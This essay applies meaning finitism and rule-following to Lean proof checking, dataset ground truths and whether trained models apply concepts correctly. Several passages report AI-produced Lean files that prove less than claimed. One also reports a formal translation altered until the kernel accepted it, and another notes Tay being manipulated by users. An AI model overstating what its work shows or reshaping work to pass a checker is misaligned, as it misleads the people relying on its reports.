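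Once there was a standard, a machine could be wrong by it. In 1994 users found that some of Intel's Pentium chips gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, when the answer is about 1.33382. Nobody proposed changing the standard to fit the chips, and Intel eventually offered to replace them.

MacKenzie's article also describes a dispute over proof. In the 1980s British defence scientists announced VIPER, a microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people, and said that a mathematical proof showed its design was correct. A company that had bought rights to the chip sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that no such proof existed. The company collapsed before the trial, so no judge had to rule on how much reasoning a proof requires or what that reasoning must cover.

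### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians now have a much stricter test. In Lean, the most widely used proof assistant, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a programming language. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math applied this test to what may be the longest proof people have written, the classification of finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into "simple" groups, roughly as they can break a whole number down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more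 than 500 articles by about a hundred people. The project's leaders announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but an important gap remained until 2004, when two mathematicians filled it with another 1,221 pages. The historical study *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, treats the classification as a good case for examining the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that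 the published proof, from 1986, depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. That proof does not work, but the theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

The kernel can check whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is what the mathematicians meant. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If somebody writes the theorem in Lean for all *natural* numbers, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

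Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover that mistake. A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If an error in the conditions meant that no numbers satisfied them, Lean would accept a proof at once, but the proof would establish nothing of interest.

To check the statement of the classification, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups. The Xena Project had not met anybody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the proof the strongest evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the list would be incomplete and the proof would have failed. But a definition that let in too much would make the claim easier to prove, so mathematicians still have a reason to read the definitions.

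Such mismatches do occur. In the same month OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, many with Lean code. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. In one paper OpenAI announced a proof of a conjecture about multiplicity that had been open since 1960, but the paper's Lean file proves only one of its corollaries. The website Artificial Wasteland examined 26 of its own Lean files in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen of the site's descriptions overstated what the files proved.

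A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating an argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning until Lean's kernel accepts the result. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not match the written one. A correct formal proof still proves its theorem, but a reader who wants to know whether the *written* argument works has to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing.

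### Who checks the checker?

People must also decide which checkers to trust. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reported a reduced version, a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a repair ready within an hour of the report.

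The developers then strengthened the checking. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also by de Moura, introduces a new kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning roughly that nobody can use it to prove a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checks that proof, which assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. Faults in the software that runs con-leche could still make it go wrong, so the developers also made a version in another programming language.

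The result is extremely reliable. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche, as the checker's creator, Breitner, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026). But as with Wittgenstein's signposts, another checker can always verify the last one, and at some point people stop and treat the checking as sufficient. They disagree about how to reach that point. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) criticises designs that store a complete record of each proof so that an independent program can recheck it. Paulson knew of no case in which such a program had caught an error that the original kernel missed, and nanoda had missed this error too.

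### Did the machine correct the mathematicians?

Group theorists relied on the 1986 argument for almost forty years. Then a company's software found counterexamples, and nobody defended the argument by saying that the profession had accepted it. On a natural reading, the machine corrected the community: the argument had been wrong all along, collective acceptance did not make it right, and a checker outside the community could show this.

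On a finitist's account of the same events, the software applied the community's standards more thoroughly than its members had. Group theorists in 1986 already held that a single counterexample defeats a claim about all groups. The agents worked from the profession's own papers, and people had written Lean's rules to capture the kind of inference that mathematicians already accepted. The community's members also decided what followed from the failure. They kept the theorem and replaced the proof, as they had kept the four-colour conjecture after Heawood refuted Kempe's proof.

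The Collatz episode favours the finitist's description, because mathematicians rejected a disproof that the kernel had accepted. If a kernel's output were the final standard of proof, Kumar would have disproved the conjecture in July. People judged the kernel by a standard they held more firmly, that no acceptable method of proof may lead to a contradiction, and they repaired the kernel. Acceptance by Lean counts as proof because mathematicians treat it as proof, under conditions they can change.

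But a realist can also explain both episodes by saying that something was wrong before anyone noticed, and that people admitted the error when they saw it. The realist is right that nobody chose the outcome. Once group theorists had settled what a group is and what a counterexample is, they could not also choose whether the 1986 assertion had counterexamples. The finitist has to accept this, as with the man in the coffin, and can add only that people settled those definitions and could have found reasons to revise them.

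The length of the new proofs raises a difficulty that Heawood's map did not. Any mathematician could look at the map and see that Kempe's method failed. Nobody will read all 43.1 million lines of Axiom's proof, so mathematicians will never accept or reject most of its steps one by one. Barnes's principle that people count the routine as correct can be stretched to cover these steps, since mathematicians accept them together by accepting the checker. But they are then mainly trusting a procedure. If it went wrong at some step and no other checker detected the error, they would have no judgment of their own about that step to compare with the procedure's result.

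## What fixes the right answer for a trained model?

Programmers wrote the rules that Lean's kernel applies, so when it rejects a proof they can find the rule responsible, but nobody writes the rule by which a trained model labels a photograph "cat". The model is given only examples, like Wittgenstein's pupil, and a few lines of arithmetic can state the resulting problem exactly.

### Three examples, two functions

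Suppose a model has three training examples. For the input 1 the output should be 2, for 2 it should be 4, and for 3 it should be 6. Most people would say that the rule is to double the input, f(x) = 2x. But another function also fits:

g(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

When x is 1, 2 or 3, one bracket is zero, so the extra term is zero and g gives the same output as f. When x is 4, the brackets are 3, 2 and 1, so g gives 8 + 6 = 14, while f gives 8.

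We can get any output we like at 4 by multiplying the extra term by a suitable number. Multiplying it by −½, for instance, gives 5, the answer Kripke's sceptic proposed for 68 + 57. A fourth example, 4 → 8, would rule out g, but 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) would still fit and would give 34 at 5. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) makes the same point with the series 2, 4, 8. Someone who doubles each number continues with 16, someone who alternates between adding 2 and adding 4 continues with 10, and a cubic formula that fits all three numbers gives 7004.

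A large neural network, the usual kind of trained model, could learn any of these. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites theorems that such networks can approximate arbitrary functions, and concludes that fitting the data does not ensure that a network does well on new inputs. Something else has to favour one function over the others.

### Why the output is 8

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) defines inductive bias as the assumptions a learning algorithm makes to generalise beyond its training data. It traces these assumptions to the model's architecture and the training method, among other sources.

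The architecture determines which functions the model can compute. If it can compute only straight lines, only 2x fits the three examples, and the output at 4 is 8. If it can compute any cubic, a + bx + cx² + dx³, infinitely many settings of the four coefficients fit the examples, and the result depends on the training method. The standard method, gradient descent, changes the coefficients in small steps that reduce the error. If all four start at zero, it arrives at the perfect fit whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum, and the output at 4 is about 7.32. If the designer asks for the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients for x² and x³, the output is 8. If the coefficients start at the values for g, the error is already zero, so training leaves them unchanged and the output is 14.

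The mix of training data matters too, including examples that seem unrelated to the disputed case. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model had to form "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where English requires "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" but the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

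Qin and colleagues repeated the training from fifty random starting points. Every model scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. The models' handling of the unicorn who doesn't sing depended largely on a second task, in which they copied statements. If the copied statements had clauses in the middle, as that sentence does, the models strongly favoured the English rule. If none did, no model learned it. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of statement, models with the same training data could end up with opposite rules, and those that settled on a rule scored either 100% or 0% on the unfamiliar sentences. Barnes, Bloor and Henry held that applications of different terms are not independent of one another, and here practice at copying statements changed how the models formed questions.

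Which rule is simplest depends on how we describe the rules, so a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself settle which answer is right. For example, g(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) looks more complex than doubling, but in a notation with a single sign for g, doubling would have to be written as g(x) − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Neural networks do tend towards simple functions, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains how more data can move them from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature, once the better predictions outweigh the extra complexity. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor can be seen as having some bias towards simplicity, so identifying a model's bias only begins to explain why the model succeeds.

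Finitists give this role to people's natural sense of similarity. Children share that sense with the people who correct them because they share a biology. A model gets its bias partly from engineers, who keep designs whose outputs look sensible to them and abandon those that answer 14. The human sense of similarity therefore shapes the model before it has seen any examples.

Neither kind of bias makes an answer right. Suppose the three pairs are a courier's prices in pounds for one, two and three parcels, and the courier charges £14 for four. A model that outputs 8 is wrong, however natural its bias. The courier's price list determines the right answer here, but for most of the words that models learn, somebody has to decide which answers are right.

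### Making a ground truth

Engineers train and score a model against answers they call its ground truth. They usually report the share of those answers that the model matches. In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) found that pattern recognition researchers before the 1980s seldom used such scores to justify learning programs, because they knew how much the scores varied with the choice of training and test data.

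The sociologist Florian Jaton spent two years in a European computer science laboratory. His paper *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017) describes how people make a ground truth for saliency detection, the task of finding what first attracts attention in a picture. In 1998 the designers of an early program for this task complained that they had no objective reference to test it against, since observers may disagree about what stands out.

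In 2007 a team led by Tie Liu made such a reference. They narrowed the question to which *one object* attracts attention first, and collected 130,099 photographs from the internet. They kept the 20,840 that in their judgement contained a single such object, so they would probably have excluded a photograph of two people arguing. Three people then drew a rectangle around the object in each picture. The team kept a picture only if the three rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common, which left about 13,000. They picked 5,000 of these at random, had nine more people draw rectangles, and used the average as the right answer.

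The people who drew the rectangles agree so well in the finished dataset partly because the team had removed the pictures that caused disagreement. The right answer was also always a rectangle, so if a bird fills 60% of its rectangle, a program that traces the bird perfectly covers only 60% of the right answer. Two other researchers noticed this in 2008 and drew exact outlines for 300 of the pictures.

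The group that Jaton observed in 2013 and 2014 wanted programs to recognise faces and several objects at once, and to rank them by importance. They chose 800 pictures, 632 of them with faces, and discussed leaving out famous basketball players because recognising a player might draw a viewer's attention. Thirty paid workers drew rectangles on the pictures. The researchers kept the areas where enough rectangles overlapped, and spent a week tracing outlines by hand. Their program outperformed its rivals on the resulting ground truth, but reviewers rejected the paper, partly because the group had not tested the program on existing ground truths. One member objected that the pictures in those mostly had a car or a bird in the middle. A year later the group submitted the same work to a smaller conference, presenting the ground truth as the main contribution, and won a prize. So other researchers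 have to accept the ground truth as well as the program that meets it.

Written instructions settle many of the smaller questions. Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, studied a collection of videos that almost a thousand people recorded with head-mounted cameras during everyday activities. The guidelines told annotators to start the label "#C is slicing an apple" when the person picks up the knife and apple and to end it when she has finished. People rarely consider whether picking up the knife is part of slicing, but a program that marks when an action begins requires a rule for this. Two annotators described each five-minute clip, and together the annotators wrote about four million sentences.

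Other choices can go unrecorded. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, discuss a popular dataset that divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and did not note which ones they were. This is sensible for someone picking mushrooms, but a model can be marked wrong for correctly calling one of them edible. The choice of classes also affects the score. One model sorted the surface of Mars into fourteen types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged these into five broader types and trained a new model, the new model reached 92%.

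Language models learn mostly from text that no annotator has labelled. The right answer during this training is whichever word the writer put next. Developers use people's judgements again when they train the model to give better replies. Högberg and colleagues note that the developers of one version of GPT-3 hired forty contractors for this, and warned that these contractors did not represent everyone who would use the model.

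### When the label is a slip

The labels can't be all that makes an answer right, because researchers regularly find labels that are wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known photo collections used to test whether programs can find cars, people and other objects. Annotators marked every object they could see, and at least eleven people then classified each one.

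| Dataset | Objects in the original labels | Objects after relabelling | Missing from the original | Missing, large and clear objects only | Wrong class in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 16,219 | 2,685 | 254 |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 22,710 | 961 | 1,026 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5,249 | 2,229 | 85 |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 3,654 | 761 | 52 |

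The original annotators rarely called a car a person, but they left out many objects. Not all of these omissions were mistakes. The makers of KITTI, a set of street scenes, had marked some regions "don't care", and Penquitt and colleagues counted the objects there as well. A distant car in such a region counts as missing only by the new standard. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least forty pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed, KITTI's missing objects fell from 22,710 to 961. The original annotators would presumably have labelled a large, plainly visible car outside those regions if they had noticed it, so leaving it out was probably a mistake.

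Statistics can deal with slips of this kind. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates how many labels are wrong in sets of test images and corrects the estimate for the checker's own errors. The checker first judged thirty images whose right labels the researchers already knew, and reached a decision on 29. The checker rejected none of the correct labels but accepted four of the fourteen wrong ones. Since this means the checker catches only about 71% of wrong labels, the researchers divide the share of labels the checker rejects by 0.71. If the checker rejects 20% of the labels in a new batch, the corrected estimate is about 28%. Fourteen wrong labels are too few for much precision, but testing the checker on more of them would improve it.

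Finitism adds little here, because finding an overlooked car doesn't require a theory of meaning. A finitist can explain why an omission counts as a mistake in one dataset and a convention in another, and can point out that the calculation relies on thirty undisputed labels.

Slips do matter for the finitist's account, because they make the ground-truth labels differ from what people collectively accept. A model loses marks for finding a real car that the annotators missed, although anybody who looked at the photograph would say the model was right. The labels are a record, made quickly and on a budget, of how people apply the word "car", and people correct the labels when they conflict with that practice.

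### When competent people disagree

Some labels stay in dispute however carefully people look. Suppose political scientists are identifying speeches that present climate change as a security threat, and one speaker says that rising seas will bring "instability". Two careful readers may understand the speech perfectly and still classify it differently.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied such cases in 14 published projects. They took 100 texts from each and wrote a codebook, a set of instructions for a yes-or-no classification. The three, all doctoral students, classified the texts independently, as did 13 language models and 165 online workers. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the texts the students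 disagreed on. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among the students and between students and models.

A language model had helped write the codebooks, which might have made them easier for other models to apply. But the main results held when the researchers used three detailed codebooks from the original projects. They conclude that when a model and a person disagree, we should not assume the model is wrong.

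Statistics can describe a disagreement and limit its effect on the results. If thirty speeches in a hundred clearly present climate change as a security threat, sixty clearly don't and ten are in dispute, the true share lies between 30% and 40%, however the ten are labelled. Nakamura and colleagues developed a more refined version of this idea. But no calculation can find the right label for the speech about instability if neither the codebook nor the ordinary use of the words determines one. The finitist's description fits this case well. When researchers clarify the codebook, they decide what it will require from then on, and a reader who chose differently under the old wording made no error.

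But people can disagree even when there is a right answer. Two radiologists may argue over a shadow on a scan until a tissue sample shows which of them was right, because both accepted in advance that the sample would settle the question. So before treating a disagreement as open, we have to ask whether the parties recognise anything that would settle it.

This also affects how we should use models as judges of other models' answers, as many developers now do. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that an answer can often have several "correct" ratings for helpfulness or toxicity, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with one another more than people do, and so may hide real divisions over questions such as what counts as hate speech. Models that learned from much the same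 text are not independent raters, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a rating is correct. It also matters which people we compare them with. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds large disagreements over individual items between groups of annotators, so it measures model judges against each group separately.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares models more fairly than a single answer key does. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more with the rest. A model is less likely to pass when the remaining annotators are inconsistent, because it has no settled standard to match.

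### When nobody has considered the case

Every photograph a model is given after training is new, but most are new only in a trivial sense. Even if nobody has labelled a particular picture of a tabby cat, "cat" is the routine answer and will stand. Statistics is again sufficient for these cases. If developers draw a thousand new photographs from the same source, have people label them in the same way and find that the model matches 950 of the labels, they can expect it to match about 95% of labels on similar photographs, give or take 1.5 percentage points.

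The estimate does not extend to things unlike anything in the sample. Imagine a collection of street scenes with the classes "pedestrian" and "cyclist" that was completed before electric scooters became common. A scooter rider stands like a pedestrian but rolls on two wheels like a cyclist. A model with only these classes may confidently put her in one of them because of its architecture and training data, but there is no label to compare its answer with. If we asked a hundred people what they would call her and eighty said "cyclist", we would learn something about how people are inclined to extend the word, and publishing the result might also help settle whether it applies to scooter riders.

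Finitism contributes most in this situation. The makers may decide that scooter riders belong with cyclists because a self-driving car needs to expect similar speeds from both. A researcher who counts people on the pavement might decide otherwise. Once the makers revise their guidelines, a model that outputs "pedestrian" for a scooter rider is wrong. According to finitism, that output wasn't wrong before the revision, and "cyclist" wouldn't have been right either. This is easier to accept about scooters than about sums, because the facts about the rider are plain and only the classification is in doubt.

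### How training a model differs from training a pupil

A model and a pupil both start from a finite set of examples and a bias towards some ways of going on, and both change in response to correction, but they are corrected differently. When a model's output misses the target label, the training procedure computes the size of the error and adjusts the model's internal values to reduce it. The output doesn't change the label, though the people who wrote the label may change it later. A teacher may let a pupil's doubtful application of a concept pass. If the teacher says an application is wrong, the pupil can ask why, and occasionally she will persuade the teacher that it was right.

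The pupil also goes on to correct other people, and in time she may teach the word herself and overrule her old teacher. Models now do part of this work, since researchers use them to label texts and judge other models' answers, and a developer may train a new model on the results. A model's labels can then serve as precedents, as a person's can. For now, people usually write the codebook, check a sample of the labels and decide whether to keep them. Nakamura and colleagues propose a more two-way process, in which researchers look for texts on which several models disagree, study those texts themselves and rewrite the codebook where it was unclear.

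The pupil never really stops being corrected, because other speakers take over from her teacher. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) contrast this with how models are tested. An ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model is tested only against a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If a benchmark from 2005 still gave nine as the number of planets, a model would lose a mark for answering eight, the number astronomers now accept.

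The contrast is less sharp outside the test. People find annotators' mistakes after a dataset is published, and the makers of the video collection that Engdahl studied updated it when outside scientists reported errors. Developers also keep correcting models after release, but mostly in batches. A user who tells a chatbot that it has misused a word can change its replies for the rest of the conversation, but this normally doesn't change the model's parameters. The developer may use such complaints to train the next version.

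There are good reasons not to let every user correct a model directly. Bechmann and Bowker (2019), in *Unsupervised by any other name*, recall Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned its behaviour from the people who talked to it. Some of them tried to make it write offensive things, and Microsoft shut it down after sixteen hours. A child also hears bad advice, but the people who give it are themselves corrected by others, and she gradually learns whom to trust. A model relies mostly on its developer to separate good advice from bad. A woman who calls scooter riders pedestrians at work may stop by the next day because a colleague objected, but a model may go on doing it in millions of conversations until its developer trains a new version.

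## Can a trained model apply a concept correctly?

A tourist who happens to stand on the right of a London escalator does what the rule requires without following it. Similarly, even after the makers of a dataset have decided that scooter riders are cyclists, a model trained on it may label a scooter rider "cyclist" without following a rule. Whether a model's output can correctly apply a concept is therefore a separate question from whether the model can be following a rule when it produces that output.

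### From finitism to machines

For outputs, meaning finitism supports an argument in five steps.

1. The past applications of a term do not determine its next application.
2. So nobody's next application is correct in advance, whether a child, a physicist or a machine makes it.
3. A new application becomes correct when the community takes it up, by using it, building on it or letting it stand.
4. What the community takes up is the application itself, such as calling this object a pendulum, and people need not consider who or what made it.
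5. So a model's output can become a correct application in the same way as a person's, and finitism gives no special reason to exclude machines.

Bloor does not draw this inference from the theory, and he and Barnes were writing about people. The first three steps are theirs, but the fourth, which an opponent should attack, is an addition. Some acts depend on who performs them. If a parrot at a baseball game says "out", the runner is not out, because only an umpire's call has that effect. Classifying things rarely works this way. If a toddler points at a weight swinging on a string and says "pendulum", a physicist can agree without considering who said it.

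Barman and colleagues apply the question of Kripke's sceptic to language models. They argue that use can explain why a model behaves correctly on cases close to its training data, but cannot justify the claim that its words keep the same meaning far beyond those cases. They are right, but the sceptic first asked the question about a woman adding 68 and 57, and her past sums cannot justify that claim about her words either. If this is a reason to deny that a model can apply a concept correctly, it is also a reason to deny that she can.

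Another objection is that a model's output does not apply a concept at all and is only a string of marks. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) asks whether language models belong with the ant and the parrot, which may reproduce the shapes or sounds of words without using language. According to Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the outputs are literally meaningless. Leighton replies that maps and diagrams have no intentions either, yet people draw inferences from them, check them for errors and act on them. Forecasters also find mistakes in weather maps produced by computer, so a map can be wrong even when no mapmaker drew its individual lines. If meaning depends partly on things outside the object that has it, as many philosophers think, an output can mean something that the model did not mean by it.

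### A verdict that changes while the model does not

A handpan is a musical instrument made of two shallow steel bowls, one upside down on top of the other. The player holds it in her lap and taps it with her fingers. Suppose a museum uses a model to sort photographs of instruments into drums, gongs, bells and other classes, and nothing in the model's training data looks quite like a handpan. When the museum buys one, the model labels it "drum". The curators disagree, because the handpan has no stretched skin, unlike the drums in their collection. They file it with the gongs and record the model's label as an error.

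Over the next ten years, handpan players join drumming groups, shops sell their instruments as hand drums, and visitors who want to see one go to the drum room. The curators get tired of redirecting these visitors and rewrite their guidelines so that "drum" covers handpans. Somebody then runs the old model, unchanged, on the same photograph. The output is still "drum", but this time the curators count it as correct.

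Nothing in the model has changed. A finitist would say that when the model first labelled the photograph, "drum" was neither right nor wrong, because earlier uses of the word had not settled the matter. The label became wrong when the curators rejected it, and their later decision made it right. The same would be true of a junior curator who said "drum" on the first day and lost the argument. Ten years later she could claim that she had been right all along, and she would be correct by the museum's present standard.

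The model's repeated use of "drum" may have helped persuade the curators, in which case its outputs served as precedents. Or the curators may have forgotten about the model and listened only to the players. Which of these happened matters to the history of the word but not to whether the label is correct, because once people treat handpans as drums, anyone or anything that labels one "drum" labels it correctly.

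Even a determined critic of claims about machine understanding can accept most of this. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that the standing of a model's output depends entirely on what people do with it. If they read it and reject it, it has the standing of a discarded move, and if nobody reads it, it has none. The claim about unread output is too strong if "standing" includes being right or wrong. Suppose an empty self-driving car brakes for a carrier bag that its model has labelled "pedestrian", and nobody looks at the log. The label is still wrong, because people had already settled that bags are not pedestrians.

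Fenoglio adds that people can judge an output to be wrong, but the error is not the model's mistake, because the model never committed itself to anything. An output can therefore be correct or incorrect even if the model is not following a rule.

### What the community theses imply

Kusch's six theses about rule-following give different results for a language model. Under thesis A, a model can follow a rule only if it now takes part in a group whose other members follow the very same rule. Many people follow the rules for "+2" and "pendulum", and training pushes a model towards these public rules, so in that respect a model is better placed than a man with a running rule of his own. It is less clear whether a model takes part in the group. Thesis B also requires taking part, but the other members need not follow the same rule. This difference matters only if a model makes up a rule, such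 as a shorthand for its own notes during a long task. If models do take part in our practices, a model could follow that shorthand under thesis B, but under thesis A it could not do so until somebody else adopted it.

Thesis C requires only that the model took part in the past. Learning from text that people wrote to one another is not enough, because it is like overhearing a conversation rather than taking part in it. The later stage of training, in which people rate the model's replies, comes closer. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, counts this stage as a first kind of "social grounding", a connection between a system's words and the practices of a community. If it satisfies C, a copy of the model on a disconnected computer could go on following rules, as Defoe's Crusoe does on his island.

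Kripke's thesis D requires only that people judge parts of the model's behaviour to be like their own when they follow the rule, not that the model be a member of their community. People make such judgements whenever they accept a model's sum or translation as they would a colleague's. A pocket calculator also passes this test, at least for sums, though few people think it follows rules. Kusch objected that nobody can ask Crusoe to explain himself. But a user can ask a language model why it wrote 1002 after 1000, and it can cite the instruction to add two. If D also requires that a rule-follower can be questioned in this way, it excludes the calculator and the solitary Crusoe but admits the language model.

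Thesis E requires only an imaginable community, so it would count any model as a rule-follower, however badly trained. Thesis F requires that people find aspects of the model's behaviour similar to their own behaviour when they follow some rule. Suppose a user asks for a border with a repeating pattern of one dash and three dots. The model produces four dots in one place, compares the line with the request and deletes the extra dot. Baker and Hacker's Crusoe does the same to his wall, except that he also looks annoyed. Individualists therefore have less reason than communitarians to exclude language models, unless they add a condition about what goes on inside a rule-follower, such as an intention to follow the rule.

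### Are a model's reasons any good?

Kusch calls the ability to explain oneself our central criterion for rule-following, so a model's explanations bear on whether it follows a rule. Fenoglio cites research in which models' reports about their own internal states were highly unreliable. A model may therefore say it added the units first when it did something quite different. But a pupil who defends 1002 by citing the order "+2" is giving a reason that other people can check without looking inside her. She isn't describing what happened in her brain either. Lyre also points out that psychologists have good grounds for distrusting human introspection.

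A better test is to challenge the explanation. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) treated a language model's opening position as a set of commitments and then challenged them. The model first had to restate its position in morally loaded words, and then to suppose an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. It stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but Muhammad found that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". To own a withdrawal is to treat the earlier claim as one's own mistake and give up whatever depended on it. For example, someone who learns that the six o'clock train is not running should also stop telling people that they will be home by seven. Muhammad tested only one system, so we can conclude little about models in general, but similar tests could be run on any of them.

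### The case for exclusion

Fenoglio relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score. If a woman says the last train leaves at eleven, she commits herself to there being no train at midnight, and others may ask what entitles her to say so. If she is wrong, they will rely on her less in future. Fenoglio argues that only the person keeps score in a conversation with a language model. People decide whether the output is correct and answer for the consequences of acting on it, and the output counts for something only if they take it up.

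Fenoglio thinks these three conditions hold however capable the model is, because the model lacks a position among people rather than an ability. Someone with such a position can be challenged and sanctioned, and bears the consequences when others stop accepting her word. No evidence about a model's behaviour could show that it had such a position, and greater fluency only makes it easier to forget that the model lacks one.

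Bloor's account of coins shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Improving the metal does not bring a disc any closer to being a coin, but people can make it one by treating it as one. Fenoglio similarly leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a comparable status, and denies only that a machine could acquire it on its own. So the argument does not exclude models in principle, but it implies that people would have to grant them that status.

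On a finitist view, the condition about uptake does not distinguish models from people either. A teacher's correction achieves nothing if her pupils and colleagues all ignore it. Whether anyone's application of a word counts as correct depends on how other people respond, so this dependence cannot disqualify a model.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, also uses Brandom and Wittgenstein to argue for exclusion. Sambrotta holds that models conform to regularities but do not respond to norms, and that their statements only simulate assertions. It is hard to say what would show the difference. Kusch's Londoner follows the escalator rule because she can regard a blocked left-hand side as a fault. A language model given the rule and a description of the blocked escalator can also call it a fault. If the model's judgement is only simulated, the difference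 must lie in the model's status rather than in what it does, which brings us back to Fenoglio's argument.

Tanswell and Berg (2025) apply the rule-following paradox to mathematics. They argue that a proof generated by a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, even if a computer verifies it or a mathematician checks it. A finitist will find "never" hard to defend, because what counts as mathematical justification depends on the standards mathematicians accept. Axiom's AI agents have already supplied a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem to replace the faulty human one. Mathematicians may decide to require more of a proof, for instance that some person should understand it, but that would be a decision about their standards, which the paradox does not settle.

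### Did AlphaGo play Go?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, argues that on Wittgenstein's view AlphaGo did not play Go, because it took no part in the shared public practice of the game. Lyre supports this with one of Wittgenstein's thought experiments. A god creates an exact copy of part of England that lasts for two minutes, and in it a man does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. Lyre reads Wittgenstein as saying that the man is not calculating, because he does not belong to a practice of mathematics.

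AlphaGo was less isolated than the two-minute man. It first learned from millions of moves in human games, and it played Lee in public under the ordinary rules. Its 37th move in the second game went against a very old principle of Go, but experts soon saw that it had been crucial to winning. So AlphaGo's moves belonged to the practice of Go by any ordinary standard. But it did almost nothing else that players do, and one can reasonably say that it made Go moves without being a Go player. It did not agree to the match, could not have complained about its opponent's conduct, and felt no regret after losing the fourth game.

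Lyre did not think this had to be true of all machines. The 2019 paper predicted that a system with fluent conversation and knowledge drawn from the internet could become a real part of the language community.

### The case for partial inclusion

By 2024, Lyre thought this had begun to happen. Language models become participants in our language to the extent that we include them in our linguistic practices, so their social grounding is a matter of degree. Lyre called this grounding "weak" because it was limited to language, and compared the strongest models' grounding at the time to a young child's.

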